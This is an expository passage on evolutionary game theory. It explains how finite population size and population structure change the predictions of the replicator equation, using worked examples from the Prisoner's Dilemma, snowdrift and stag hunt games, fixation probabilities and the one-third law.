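# How Finite Populations and Population Structure Change the Predictions of Replicator Dynamics

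## The replicator equation and what it assumes

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread through a population when each behaviour's success depends on what others do. Biologists apply it to fighting, mating and mutual help among animals, and social scientists apply it to habits that people copy from one another. Its most widely used tool is the replicator equation, in which a behaviour's share of the population grows whenever its payoff is above the population average. The equation assumes an infinitely large population in which any individual is equally likely to meet any other. Real populations are finite, so chance can outweigh a small advantage. They also have structure, meaning that individuals meet neighbours, kin or colleagues far more often than strangers. Both departures can raise or lower the amount of cooperation that the theory predicts, and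 the replicator equation's predictions are the baseline for measuring that change.

### A game played by a whole population

Li Richter and Lehtonen (2023), in *Half a century of evolutionary games*, contrast adaptation to water or air, which stay the same, with adaptation to other organisms, where the environment often consists of the evolving population itself.

A game puts this into numbers by listing the available strategies, meaning rules of behaviour such as "always help", and giving a payoff for every pairing. With n strategies, the payoffs form an n × n table called the payoff matrix, whose entry a_ij is what a player of strategy i earns from meeting a player of strategy j. In a population game, each individual has a strategy, meets others and collects payoffs, and the payoffs determine which strategies become more common. Individuals don't have to study the table and choose a strategy,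 as the two rational players in classical game theory do.

*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) distinguishes two ways that strategies with higher payoffs can spread, and the replicator equation describes both. In the genetic interpretation, payoff is reproductive success, and offspring inherit their parent's strategy. In the cultural interpretation, individuals imitate those who are doing better.

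The genetic interpretation of payoffs came first. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, treated payoffs as contributions to an animal's reproductive success and asked which ways of fighting would survive natural selection. They could test whether a population would stay as it was, but they didn't describe how it would change if it did not. Taylor and Jonker (1978) added that description in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*.

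### The equation

Taylor and Jonker needed little more than the definition of a share. Suppose that n_i individuals out of a total of N use strategy i, and that their number grows at the rate f_i, so that dn_i/dt = f_i n_i. The share x_i = n_i/N rises only if strategy i is growing faster than the population as a whole. Differentiating the fraction gives the replicator equation:

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄), where f_i = Σ_j a_ij x_j and f̄ = Σ_i x_i f_i

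Here f_i is the average payoff to strategy i, given the current mix of opponents, and f̄ is the average over the whole population. Because of the factor x_i, a strategy that nobody uses cannot grow, however well it would do. (One can also build the equation up from single births, deaths and acts of imitation, which is the way to find out how well a finite population follows it.)

With only two strategies, cooperate (C) and defect (D), a single number describes the population: the share x of cooperators. The average payoff is then f̄ = x f_C + (1−x) f_D, and the equation shrinks to

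dx/dt = x(1−x)(f_C − f_D)

The direction of change depends on the sign of f_C − f_D, and the product x(1−x) affects only the speed. For a given payoff difference, change is fastest when the population is evenly split.

### Four games and their outcomes

Adding the same constant to every payoff, or multiplying them all by a positive number, can change only how fast the replicator dynamics run. So if mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than mutual defection, we can set those payoffs to 1 and 0. The remaining two payoffs are S, for a cooperator facing a defector, and T, for that defector.

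| Payoff to the row player | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | S |
| Defect | T | 0 |

A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x, so f_C = x + S(1−x), while f_D = Tx. The difference is

f_C − f_D = S − (S+T−1)x

This is a straight line in x. It approaches S when cooperators are very rare and 1−T when almost everyone cooperates, and the signs of those two values determine the outcome. If the signs match, one strategy earns more at every mix and takes over. If they differ, the line crosses zero at x* = S/(S+T−1), where the two strategies earn the same. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2008) uses this scheme as the baseline for its simulations of structured populations.

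| Game | Payoffs | Outcome from any mixed start |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | S < 0, T > 1 | Full defection |
| Snowdrift game | S > 0, T > 1 | Coexistence at x* |
| Stag hunt | S < 0, T < 1 | Full cooperation if the starting share is above x*, full defection if below |
| Harmony game | S > 0, T < 1 | Full cooperation |

The harmony game poses no dilemma. *Evolutionary game theory*, a later review by the same team (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009), gives convenient numbers for the other three games.

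In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Subtracting 1 from each payoff and halving the result gives S = −1/2 and T = 2. Suppose that 90% of the population cooperates. On the original payoffs, a cooperator earns 2.7 on average and a defector 4.6, so cooperation declines. Defectors still earn more at every lower share of cooperators, so the population ends up all defecting, and everyone earns 1 instead of the 3 they would earn if everyone cooperated.

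The snowdrift game is named after two drivers stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each would rather the other shovelled, but would rather shovel than stay stuck. Suppose the payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 1 for a lone cooperator and 5 for a lone defector. When 10% of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 1.2 on average and defectors 0.5, so the cooperators' share grows. When 60% cooperates, cooperators earn 2.2 and defectors 3, so it shrinks. The equilibrium is one third cooperators, as the formula gives with S = 1/3 and T = 5/3, and a population disturbed from that mix returns to it. Both types then earn about 1.67, well below the 3 they would earn if everyone cooperated.

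In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose each hunter gets 6 from a shared stag and 1 from hunting a stag alone and failing, while a hare hunter gets 5 if the other hunter goes for the stag and 2 if both hunt hares. Then x* is one half, and stag hunting takes over only if it starts above that share. If 40% of the population starts as stag hunters, they earn 3 against the hare hunters' 3.2 and die out. If 60% do, they earn 4 against 3.8 and take over. If the payoff for two hare hunters rises from 2 to 3, x* moves to two thirds. Hare hunting is then risk-dominant, meaning that it wins from the larger range of starting shares.

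One special case of the Prisoner's Dilemma recurs throughout the theory of structured populations. In the donation game a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b greater than c. Two cooperators each net b−c, a lone cooperator gets −c, the defector who exploits one gets b, and two defectors get nothing. Against a population with a share x of cooperators, f_C = bx − c and f_D = bx, so

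dx/dt = −c x(1−x)

The benefit b cancels out, however large it is, because cooperators and defectors receive it equally often, while only cooperators bear the cost c. *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks* (2020) includes a numerical run that starts with 19 cooperators for every defector, and the defectors still take over. The ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks as e^(−ct), so with c = 1 it falls from 19 to 1 to an even split after about 3 units of time, and to 1 to 19 after about 6.

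### Evolutionary stability

Maynard Smith and Price wanted to know why animals with dangerous weapons so often fight by rules: snakes that wrestle without biting, for instance. The accepted answer was that restraint benefits the species. They looked instead for an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: roughly, one that no rare mutant can outperform once most of the population has adopted it. Write E(I, J) for the payoff to strategy I against strategy J. Then I is an ESS if, for every other strategy J, either

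- E(I, I) > E(J, I), so that the mutant does worse against the residents, or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J), so that the mutant ties against the residents but does worse against its own kind.

A strategy that meets the first condition against every rival is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning it is the only best reply to itself. With the payoffs 1, S, T and 0, defection is a strict Nash equilibrium when S < 0, and cooperation is one when T < 1. The stag hunt therefore has two, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the harmony game have one each, and the snowdrift game has none. The ESS in the snowdrift game is to cooperate with probability x*. Every rival earns the same payoff against this strategy as it earns against itself, so it does not meet the first condition, but it does meet the second.

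Tied payoffs can leave a strategy open to replacement. Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five fighting strategies. Hawk, which always attacks, lost 19.5 points on average against its own kind, while Mouse, which flees from any dangerous attack, gained 19.5 against Hawk, so all-out war was not stable. They judged Retaliator, which fights by the rules unless attacked, to be an ESS. But Mouse earned 29.0 against Retaliator, exactly what Retaliator earned against itself, and the two also tied against Mouse. Retaliator meets the rough definition of an ESS but narrowly fails the formal one. Selection does not keep Mouse rare in a population of Retaliators, and Maynard Smith and Price calculated that once Mouse passes 7%, a more aggressive strategy that probes for weakness displaces Retaliator. Mouse can reach that share by chance in a finite population but not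 in an infinite one.

Taylor and Jonker connected this static test to the equation by proving that a population near an ESS returns to it, except in borderline cases. With two strategies, the converse also holds. With three or more, a mix can be stable under the equation without being an ESS, and if generations are discrete, a population may overshoot an ESS and spiral away from it.

### How strongly payoffs count

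A game may be a small part of an animal's life. Selection intensity measures how strongly its payoffs affect reproduction or imitation, and modellers write it as w or β depending on the model. One common choice sets fitness at f = 1 − w + wπ, where π is the payoff from the game and 1 is a background fitness that everyone shares. At w = 0 the game has no effect, and at w = 1 it is all that counts. For imitation, the usual choice is the Fermi rule, borrowed from statistical physics. An individual compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen model and copies the model's strategy with probability

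1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_model − π_own)))

Suppose the role model's payoff is one point higher than the learner's. With β = 0.1, the chance of copying is 52.5%, and with β = 10 it is above 99.99%. Weak selection is the limit in which w or β is so small that payoffs barely affect the odds.

In the replicator equation, the intensity of selection, w, doesn't affect where the population ends up. Putting f = 1 − w + wπ into the two-strategy equation multiplies the right-hand side by w, so halving w doubles the time to reach the same outcome. Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010) point out in *Universality of weak selection* that selection intensity matters much more in a finite population, because it sets the balance between selection and chance.

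### What each assumption removes

Roca and colleagues list four assumptions behind the equation: the population is infinite, individuals meet at random, there is no mutation, and shares change in proportion to payoff differences.

Assuming an infinite population removes drift, the change in shares caused by chance alone. In a population of 100, a single chance birth or act of imitation moves a strategy's share by one percentage point, possibly in the direction that selection opposes. In an infinite population, these chance events average out. A strategy also cannot go extinct, because its share can shrink towards zero forever without reaching it, whereas in a population of 100 the last cooperator can die. Finite size also has a small effect unrelated to chance. Individuals do not play against themselves, so each cooperator has one fewer cooperator to meet than each defector does. In the donation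 game, this increases the defectors' advantage from c to c + b/(N−1).

Uniform mixing removes local correlation between players' strategies. Suppose cooperators meet cooperators with probability p and defectors meet cooperators with probability q. In the donation game, the expected payoff of a cooperator minus that of a defector is then b(p−q) − c. Uniform mixing sets both p and q equal to x, which is why b cancelled out of the equation. Any arrangement that makes p larger than q, such as cooperators living in clusters, restores the b term. Physicists call the well-mixed result mean-field, after a method for studying magnets that replaces the separate pulls of an atom's neighbours with a single average pull. Similarly, each player in the replicator equation in effect faces an opponent who plays the average strategy of the population.

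The replicator equation assumes no mutation, so a strategy that starts at zero stays there, and full defection and full cooperation are resting points in every game. *On the number of equilibria of the replicator-mutator dynamics* (2023) studies an extended equation in which a fraction q of offspring switch strategy. With q at 1%, the numerical Prisoner's Dilemma above settles at about 1% cooperators instead of none. Mutation changes the infinite-population result only slightly here, but in a finite population it keeps any strategy from being lost for good.

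The proportional response matters least when there are two strategies and everyone mixes. If individuals switched to the better strategy at a fixed rate, however small its lead, the population would reach the same final state at a different speed. On networks, changing the update rule, the procedure that determines who imitates or replaces whom, can reverse a result.

Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory*, add a fifth, usually unstated assumption that the game is the only source of differences in fitness. They work through a Prisoner's Dilemma in which crowding limits population size. Defectors take over if both types would grow equally fast when alone and rare, but the two types coexist if cooperators would grow more than 25% faster. They believe this happens in yeast. Some cells make an enzyme that breaks down sugar, at a cost to themselves,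 and 99% of the product drifts away to cells that don't make the enzyme. On the standard reading the producers should vanish, but in the laboratory they persist, largely because the 1% they keep gives them an advantage when rare. Models of finite and structured populations have dropped the other assumptions one by one, but most retain this one.

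## How closely, and for how long, a finite population follows the equation

To find out how well a finite population follows the replicator equation, theorists start with a rule for single births or acts of imitation. From this rule they calculate the probability that the number of cooperators, i, rises or falls by one in a population of N individuals, and see what happens as N grows. Large populations follow the equation closely for a while, but whether they still agree with it in the long run depends on the game.

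### One birth or one act of imitation at a time

The Moran process, a standard model in population genetics, keeps the population size fixed. Each step consists of one birth and one death:

1. One individual reproduces, and each individual's chance of being the parent is proportional to its fitness.
2. The offspring has its parent's strategy.
3. The offspring takes the place of a randomly chosen individual, whatever that individual's fitness.

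The number of cooperators rises by one when the parent is a cooperator and the individual that dies is a defector. If f_C and f_D are the fitnesses of the two types, the probabilities of a rise and a fall are

T+ = [i f_C / (i f_C + (N−i) f_D)] × (N−i)/N

T− = [(N−i) f_D / (i f_C + (N−i) f_D)] × i/N

Otherwise the individual that dies has the same strategy as the newborn, and i stays the same.

In the donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.5, adding 0.5 to every payoff ensures that none is negative. If five of ten individuals cooperate, each cooperator can meet four other cooperators and five defectors, so it earns 0.44 on average, while a defector earns 1.06. With fitness 1 − w + wπ and w = 0.9, f_C is 0.5 and f_D is 1.05. The probability of gaining a cooperator, T+, is then 16.1%, and the probability of losing one, T−, is 33.9%. Although selection favours defectors, nearly one in three changes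 in the number of cooperators is an increase.

The Moran process suits genes better than habits. Each individual's chance of being the parent depends on everybody's fitness, so as a model of imitation it would require people to know how the whole population is doing. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, proposed a rule that needs only two payoffs. At each step, a random learner compares its payoff with that of a random role model, and copies the role model's strategy with probability

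p = 1/2 + (w/2)(π_model − π_own)/Δ

Here Δ is the largest payoff difference possible in the game, which keeps p between 0 and 1. Learners sometimes copy a role model who is doing worse. The number of cooperators rises when the learner is a defector, the role model is a cooperator and the learner copies, so

T± = (i/N) × ((N−i)/N) × [1/2 ± (w/2)(π_C − π_D)/Δ]

In the population of ten, T+ is 7.9% and T− is 17.1%.

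This linear rule cannot represent very strong selection: even at w = 1, a learner may copy a slightly worse role model almost half the time. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, used the Fermi rule instead, which allows selection of any strength. The probabilities become

T± = (i/N) × ((N−i)/N) / (1 + e^(∓β(π_C − π_D)))

The Fermi rule also makes the mathematics easier, because the ratio T−/T+ is simply e^(−β(π_C − π_D)).

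Reproduction and imitation can produce similar dynamics. Suppose that fitness is an exponential function of payoff, e^(βπ), and that a learner copies a role model with a probability equal to the role model's share of their combined fitness. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) points out that this is the Fermi rule. The Moran process with the same exponential fitness has the same ratio T−/T+, so when the number of cooperators changes, it is as likely to rise under one process as under the other, although the two run at different speeds.

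### From single steps to a smooth curve

A round is N steps, so in pairwise comparison each individual is the learner about once per round. Each step raises the share x = i/N by 1/N with probability T+ and lowers it by 1/N with probability T−. The average change over a round is N × (1/N) × (T+ − T−), in which N cancels to leave T+ − T−. Each step also adds about (T+ + T−)/N² to the variance, so a round adds about (T+ + T−)/N, and the typical random deviation is the square root of that.

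Traulsen and colleagues derived this formally. They started from the master equation, which gives the probability of each value of i after each step, and expanded it for large N. The result is

dx/dt = (T+ − T−) + √((T+ + T−)/N) ξ

where ξ is random noise that is independent from moment to moment. Physicists call the T+ − T− term the drift term, whereas Traulsen and Hauert note that in biology "drift" means the noise. Both terms are zero when everyone has the same strategy, so a lost strategy stays lost.

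Under either form of pairwise comparison, T+ + T− equals x(1−x), whatever the payoffs. In an evenly split population of 100, the random change over a round is typically 5 percentage points, and in a population of 10,000 it is half a point. By comparison, weak selection in a donation game with c = 1 and β = 0.01 lowers the cooperators' share by only an eighth of a point per round. The change due to selection grows in proportion to time, and the typical random change in proportion to its square root, so selection eventually has the larger effect if both strategies survive long enough. With 10,000 individuals, the two effects are equal after 16 rounds. With 100, this would take 1,600 rounds, but drift alone eliminates one of the strategies after about 140 on average. The equation's accuracy therefore depends on N multiplied by the selection intensity, and it can be a poor guide even to a fairly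 large population if selection is weak.

As N goes to infinity, the noise vanishes, leaving dx/dt = T+ − T−. For each update rule, the table gives this limit and the probabilities for a population of ten with five cooperators.

| Update rule | T+ | T− | Limit of dx/dt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moran process, w = 0.9 | 16.1% | 33.9% | x(1−x)(f_C − f_D)/f̄ |
| Linear pairwise comparison, w = 0.9 | 7.9% | 17.1% | (w/Δ) x(1−x)(π_C − π_D) |
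| Fermi rule, β = 1 | 8.8% | 16.2% | x(1−x) tanh(β(π_C − π_D)/2) |

Linear pairwise comparison gives the standard replicator equation, apart from a constant that sets the speed. The Moran process gives Maynard Smith's 1982 adjusted replicator equation, which divides the fitness advantage by the average fitness f̄. The Fermi rule's limit is neither of these (*Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, 2010), but it approaches the standard equation under weak selection. With two strategies, all three limits have the same rest points and the same direction of change between them. Maynard Smith had asked whether the standard or the adjusted equation describes evolution better, and Traulsen and colleagues answered that it depends entirely on how individuals reproduce or imitate.

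### The Prisoner's Dilemma in a population of 200

To test the approximation, Traulsen and colleagues simulated the donation game above, again with b = 1, c = 0.5 and w = 0.9. They started with 10% defectors in a population of 200 and averaged the results of a million runs. Defectors took over under both rules, but much faster under the Moran process. The equations predict this difference, with defectors reaching half the population after 7.3 rounds in the standard equation and 4.3 in the adjusted one. The Moran process is faster because it divides the defectors' payoff advantage by the average fitness, which starts just below 1 and falls as defectors spread, while linear pairwise comparison divides it by 1.5, the largest payoff difference in the game.

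Traulsen and colleagues then varied N and compared the simulations with each equation at the time when that equation predicts an even split. The gap between the average across runs and the prediction shrank in proportion to 1/N, and so did the variance between runs. The equation with noise matched the simulations closely.

As the population grows, a single run approaches the equation more slowly than the average does, because its typical error is the square root of the variance. Making a single run ten times as accurate takes a population a hundred times as large. Under linear pairwise comparison, a small-noise calculation puts a typical run with 200 individuals about 12 percentage points away from the predicted even split, and a run with 20,000 about 1 point away. Most of this error is in the timing. At the start there are only 20 defectors, and a few lucky or unlucky events among them bring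 the takeover forward or delay it. After that, the run follows much the same curve, earlier or later.

### A cycle that reverses below a critical size

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the choice of update rule affects only the speed. Traulsen and colleagues found a larger effect in Richard Dawkins's Battle of the Sexes, a game between a population of males and a population of females. Males are either faithful or philandering, and females are either fast or coy, which means they insist on a long courtship. When most males philander, coy females do better than fast ones. Once most females are coy, faithful males do better. When most males are faithful, fast females do better because they skip the long courtship, and then philandering males do better again.

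In the standard replicator equation, the strategy shares follow closed loops around the even mix forever. Traulsen and colleagues found no closed loops in finite populations. Under linear pairwise comparison, the population spirals outwards on average until one sex loses a strategy. The larger N is, the slower the spiral.

The adjusted equation predicts the opposite, an inward spiral to the even mix. Dividing by average fitness changes how fast a single population evolves but not the path it takes. Here, though, males gain whatever females lose, so the two populations speed up and slow down at different points of the cycle, and the loop tightens. Under the Moran process, noise opposes this inward pull with an outward push that shrinks as 1/N. Above a critical population size, the pull is stronger and the even mix is stable. Below it, the population spirals outwards and one strategy disappears.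 The critical size is smaller when selection is stronger, because stronger selection increases the pull. A small population can therefore move in the opposite direction to what its infinite-population limit predicts.

### Why the approximation holds for a limited time

Large populations follow the equation closely because of the law of large numbers. In a short interval, a large population takes many steps of size 1/N, but its shares hardly change, so the odds of each step stay almost constant. Random effects therefore average out over the interval, and over any fixed number of successive intervals. Thomas Kurtz proved a general theorem of this kind in 1970. As *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (2026) restates it, for any fixed time limit T and tolerance ε, nearly all runs stay within ε of the equation's solution up to time T when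 N is large enough.

Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, showed that, for large enough N, the probability that any share strays from the equation's solution by ε or more before time T is at most a constant times e^(−cε²N), where c is positive. Kara and Martins (2023), in *Differential Equation Approximations for Population Games using Elementary Probability*, point out that Benaïm and Weibull left readers to work out c and the required N. Their own bound is weaker, but every constant in it is explicit. When each individual revises its strategy once per unit of time on average, the variance at time t is at most (2/N) t e^(2Lt), where L limits how fast solutions from two nearby starting points can separate.

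Such guarantees cover the worst case and can be very loose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma simulation with linear pairwise comparison, L is 0.3, and the bound on the variance for 200 individuals at 7.3 rounds is 5.9, more than ten times the largest variance that population shares can have. The theorem shows that some population size is large enough, but simulation is a better way to find out whether 200 individuals are enough.

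The bound has to grow with time, as the stag hunt shows. Under the equation, a population that starts exactly at the unstable share x* stays there forever. In a finite population, noise pushes the share away from x* by an amount of order 1/√N, and selection then makes this gap grow exponentially. The population therefore leaves x* after a number of rounds proportional to ln N, so a population a thousand times as large stays only a little longer.

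Stable states are different, because selection corrects small deviations. Benaïm and Weibull proved that a population near a stable state of the equation stays near it for a time that grows exponentially with N. But it need not stay for ever. They give two conditions under which a population must end up with a single strategy:

- As long as the population is mixed, a user of any strategy may switch to another.
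- Nobody switches to a strategy that nobody uses.

Imitation without mutation meets both conditions. From any mixed population, there is some chance, however small, that a run of imitation events eliminates one strategy. Given unlimited time, this is certain to happen, and the lost strategy cannot return.

Over a fixed time T, the population follows the equation more closely as its size N grows. But for any fixed N, one strategy eventually takes over, even in the snowdrift game, where the equation predicts permanent coexistence.

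### How long a takeover takes

Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, calculated the average time that a single mutant's descendants need to take over a population under the Moran process, counting only the cases in which they succeed. The table shows how this time grows with population size when the population is large, ignoring constant factors.

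| Game | Steps | Rounds of N steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (one strategy dominates) | N ln N | ln N |
| Stag hunt (coordination) | N ln N | ln N |
| No selection | N² | N |
| Snowdrift game (coexistence) | Exponential in N | Exponential in N |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors multiply exponentially while they are rare, and the last cooperators decline exponentially, so both phases take a number of rounds proportional to ln N. For the donation game above with w = 0.9 and N = 100, Antal and Scheuring's large-population formula gives about 1,600 steps. Without selection, a takeover takes on average exactly N(N−1) steps, or 9,900, because the defectors' share changes only by chance. With 10,000 individuals, a takeover takes about 320,000 steps with selection and 100 million without it.

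In the stag hunt, a single stag hunter among hare hunters starts on the losing side of x*, where selection works against its strategy until the strategy has spread past that point. The probability that stag hunting takes over falls exponentially with population size. When it does take over, it does so quickly, because a strategy that stays on the losing side for long almost always dies out.

Antal and Scheuring also proved that, in any given game, a successful takeover takes the same time on average whichever strategy wins. A lone defector takes as long to take over a population of cooperators as a lone cooperator takes to take over a population of defectors, though the cooperator succeeds far less often. This is because a successful takeover by one strategy, reversed, is a takeover by the other through the same states, apart from the last step. Reversal changes the probability of every such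 history by the same factor, so long and short takeovers occur in the same proportions in both directions.

These growth rates apply to large populations, and when a payoff advantage is small, the population may have to be very large. In one dominance game studied by Antal and Scheuring, the better strategy had only a slight advantage once it was common, and takeover in a small population took longer than it would have without selection. In a nearly tied coexistence game, small populations lost a strategy faster than they would have by chance alone, and the time to lose one grew exponentially only at larger N. Antal and Scheuring also evaluated the exact formula for about 50,000 random payoff tables at each population size from 2 to 100, and found no coordination game in which selection slowed takeover.

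### How long coexistence lasts

In the snowdrift game, both the equation and the finite population are right, but on different timescales. Zhou and Qian (2011), in *Fixation, transient landscape and diffusion's dilemma in stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, describe the situation as a landscape, whose height at x is

ψ(x) = −∫₀ˣ ln(T+/T−) dy

where T+ and T− are evaluated at each share y between 0 and x. The replicator equation always moves downhill. A finite population mostly does so too, but it occasionally climbs, and the odds of a climb fall exponentially with its height multiplied by N. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a slope, the stag hunt is a hill between two valleys, and the snowdrift game is a single valley in which the population waits until chance carries it over one of the rims.

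Take the snowdrift game with S = 0.5 and T = 1.5, where T is again a payoff and not a time, under the Fermi rule. In a large population, the payoff difference is π_C − π_D = 0.5 − x, so x* is one half. Since ln(T+/T−) is β(0.5 − x), the landscape is ψ(x) = −βx(1−x)/2. It is 0 at both ends and −0.125β in the middle. To lose a strategy, the population has to climb 0.125β, so the time to lose coexistence grows roughly as

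exp(0.125βN)

For β = 1, this factor is about 3.5 at N = 10 and about 270,000 at N = 100. It shows how the waiting time grows with N, but it is not a number of rounds because it omits the prefactor, a multiplier that changes much more slowly with N. Traulsen and Hauert derive an exact formula for single-step processes that gives the average waiting times.

| Starting from an even split, β = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
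|---|---|---|
| exp(0.125βN) | 3.5 | 270,000 |
| Average rounds until one strategy is lost | 20 | Nearly 600,000 |
| The same without selection (β = 0) | 13 | About 140 |

If everyone reconsidered their strategy once a day, coexistence among 10 people would last about three weeks on average, only slightly longer than under chance alone. Among 100 people, it would last about 1,600 years. The exponent depends only on βN, so a population of 1,000 with β = 0.1 has the same exponential factor as one of 100 with β = 1. With β = 0.01, a population of 100 has an exponential factor of only 1.13, so selection hardly prolongs coexistence.

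Coexistence times vary widely around their average. *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games* (Assaf and Mobilia, 2010) describes coexistence as a metastable state, one that looks permanent but eventually decays. After the population has settled near x*, the probability that both strategies are still present falls as e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average lifetime of coexistence. The chance of losing a strategy in the next round therefore doesn't depend on how long coexistence has lasted. One population in ten loses a strategy within about a tenth of the average lifetime.

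The equation with noise, which worked well in the Prisoner's Dilemma simulations, can be badly wrong about these lifetimes. It describes small fluctuations around x* correctly but gets the probability of the long, unlikely climb away from x* wrong. In the example with N = 100, its exponential factor is about 12% too small at β = 1 and too small by a factor of about 100,000 at β = 5. Assaf and Mobilia avoid the problem by approximating the master equation directly, and their results agree closely with simulations at finite selection intensities. Zhou and Qian found that in coordination games, the equation with noise can even wrongly predict which strategy prevails over long periods.

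The game with S = 0.5 and T = 1.5 is unusually symmetric, since the climb is equally high on both sides. In the snowdrift game with S = 1/3 and T = 5/3, the equilibrium is at one third cooperators, and the climb to full defection is only 0.056β, against 0.222β to full cooperation. With β = 1 and N = 100, the exponential factor is about 260, compared with 270,000 in the symmetric game, and fewer than one population in a million ends up all cooperating.

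Chalub and Souza (2026), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, generalized this asymmetry. They examined when the final outcome of the Moran process corresponds to the stable states of the replicator equation as N grows and fitness differences shrink more slowly than 1/N. In two-player games, the two always correspond under dominance and coordination, but under coexistence they correspond only if x* is exactly one half. The probability of ending with full cooperation then approaches one half from any mixed starting share. For any other x*, this probability approaches 0 or 1, as if one strategy dominated.

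Even when x* = 1/2, a population is equally likely to end up all cooperating or all defecting only in the limit of weakening selection. In the symmetric snowdrift game with β = 1 and N = 100, about 72% of populations end up all defecting, because a cooperator has one fewer cooperator to meet than a defector does.

Chalub and Souza's test considers only where a population ends up, regardless of how long it takes to get there. The replicator equation fails this test for the snowdrift game with one third cooperators, even though that mix can last a very long time. With β = 1 and N = 1,000, the exponential factor in its lifetime is about 10²⁴.

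## The chance that one mutant takes over a well-mixed population

Without further mutation, a finite population always ends up with a single strategy, so a mutant strategy either takes over or dies out. Its fixation probability, ρ, is the chance that one mutant's descendants or imitators take over the whole population. The outcome depends on chance as well as payoffs, so a mutant that earns more than the residents often dies out, and one that earns less occasionally takes over.

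### The exact formula and the 1/N benchmark

Let φ_i be the probability that strategy A takes over when there are i A-players and N−i B-players. The next step adds an A-player, removes one or changes nothing, so

φ_i = T+ φ_{i+1} + T− φ_{i−1} + (1 − T+ − T−) φ_i

with φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1. Steps that change nothing drop out, leaving T+(φ_{i+1} − φ_i) = T−(φ_i − φ_{i−1}). Each additional A-player therefore raises the chance of a takeover by γ_i = T−/T+ times as much as the one before. The first A-player raises it from 0 to ρ, the second adds ργ_1, the third adds ργ_1γ_2, and so on. All N additions must sum to 1, which gives

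ρ = 1 / (1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2⋯γ_{N−1})

Traulsen and Hauert derive the formula this way for any process in which the number of A-players changes by at most one per step. In the Moran process, γ_i is f_B/f_A, the residents' fitness divided by the mutants' fitness when there are i mutants.

Without selection, every γ_i is 1, so ρ is 1/N. This makes sense because the whole population eventually descends from one of its N present members, and each is equally likely to be that ancestor. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, used 1/N as the benchmark. Selection favours A replacing B if ρ is above 1/N and opposes it if ρ is below. Nρ is how many times as likely a mutant is to take over as it would be without selection.

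A mutant can have a better than neutral chance of taking over and still usually die out. If A-players always have r times the fitness of B-players, the sum is a geometric series and ρ = (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/r^N). In a population of 100, a mutant with a constant 10% fitness advantage takes over 9.1% of the time, which is about nine times the neutral chance of 1%, and dies out the other 90.9% of the time.

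### The one-third law

In a game, the advantage changes as the mutants spread. Suppose an A-player earns a against another A-player and b against a B-player, while a B-player earns c against an A-player and d against another B-player. (In this general table, b and c are not the benefit and cost of the donation game.) With fitness 1 − w + wπ and a very small w, γ_i is approximately 1 − w(π_A − π_B). To the same accuracy, multiplying several γs amounts to adding up their payoff differences. The difference at i mutants enters N−i of the products in the formula, so

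1/ρ ≈ N − w Σ_i (N−i)(π_A − π_B)

where the sum runs from i = 1 to N−1. Payoffs count most while the mutant strategy is rare. Working out the sum gives the expansion of Nowak and colleagues:

Nρ ≈ 1 / [1 − (w/6)(αN − β)], where α = a + 2b − c − 2d and β = 2a + b + c − 4d

Selection favours A replacing B if αN > β. In a large population this becomes a + 2b > c + 2d, which means that A earns more than B when A-players make up one third of the population. In a coordination game such as the stag hunt, A earns more only when its share of the population is above the unstable equilibrium x*. So a single A-player is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant if x* is below one third, a result known as the one-third law.

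In the earlier stag hunt, where a shared stag is worth 6 to each hunter, x* is one half. Selection then opposes a lone stag hunter among hare hunters as strongly as a lone hare hunter among stag hunters. If a shared stag is worth 8 instead, x* falls to one quarter, and selection favours stag hunting in any population larger than β/α = 14. The replicator equation predicts that a single stag hunter fails in both games.

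By symmetry, selection favours B replacing A only if x* is above two thirds. Selection therefore opposes replacement in both directions whenever x* lies between one third and two thirds, even though one strategy is usually risk-dominant. In a snowdrift game, A earns more than B when A's frequency is below x*, so selection instead favours a lone A-player if x* is above one third.

### Why one third?

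*The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics* (Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak, 2007) explains the figure of one-third by examining how invasion attempts unfold in the Moran process. Starting with one neutral mutant, a population of size N spends an average of N/j steps with j mutants before the mutant strategy dies out or takes over. In a population of ten, that is 10 steps with one mutant but only 1.1 with nine, because most attempts fail early.

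Most of the steps with one mutant have no effect, however, because a resident usually replaces another resident. Only a fraction 2j(N−j)/N² of the steps at j change the number of mutants. Multiplying this fraction by N/j gives 2(N−j)/N such steps, which is 1.8 with one mutant and 0.2 with nine. The weights decrease linearly as the mutants spread, like the factor N−i in the expansion.

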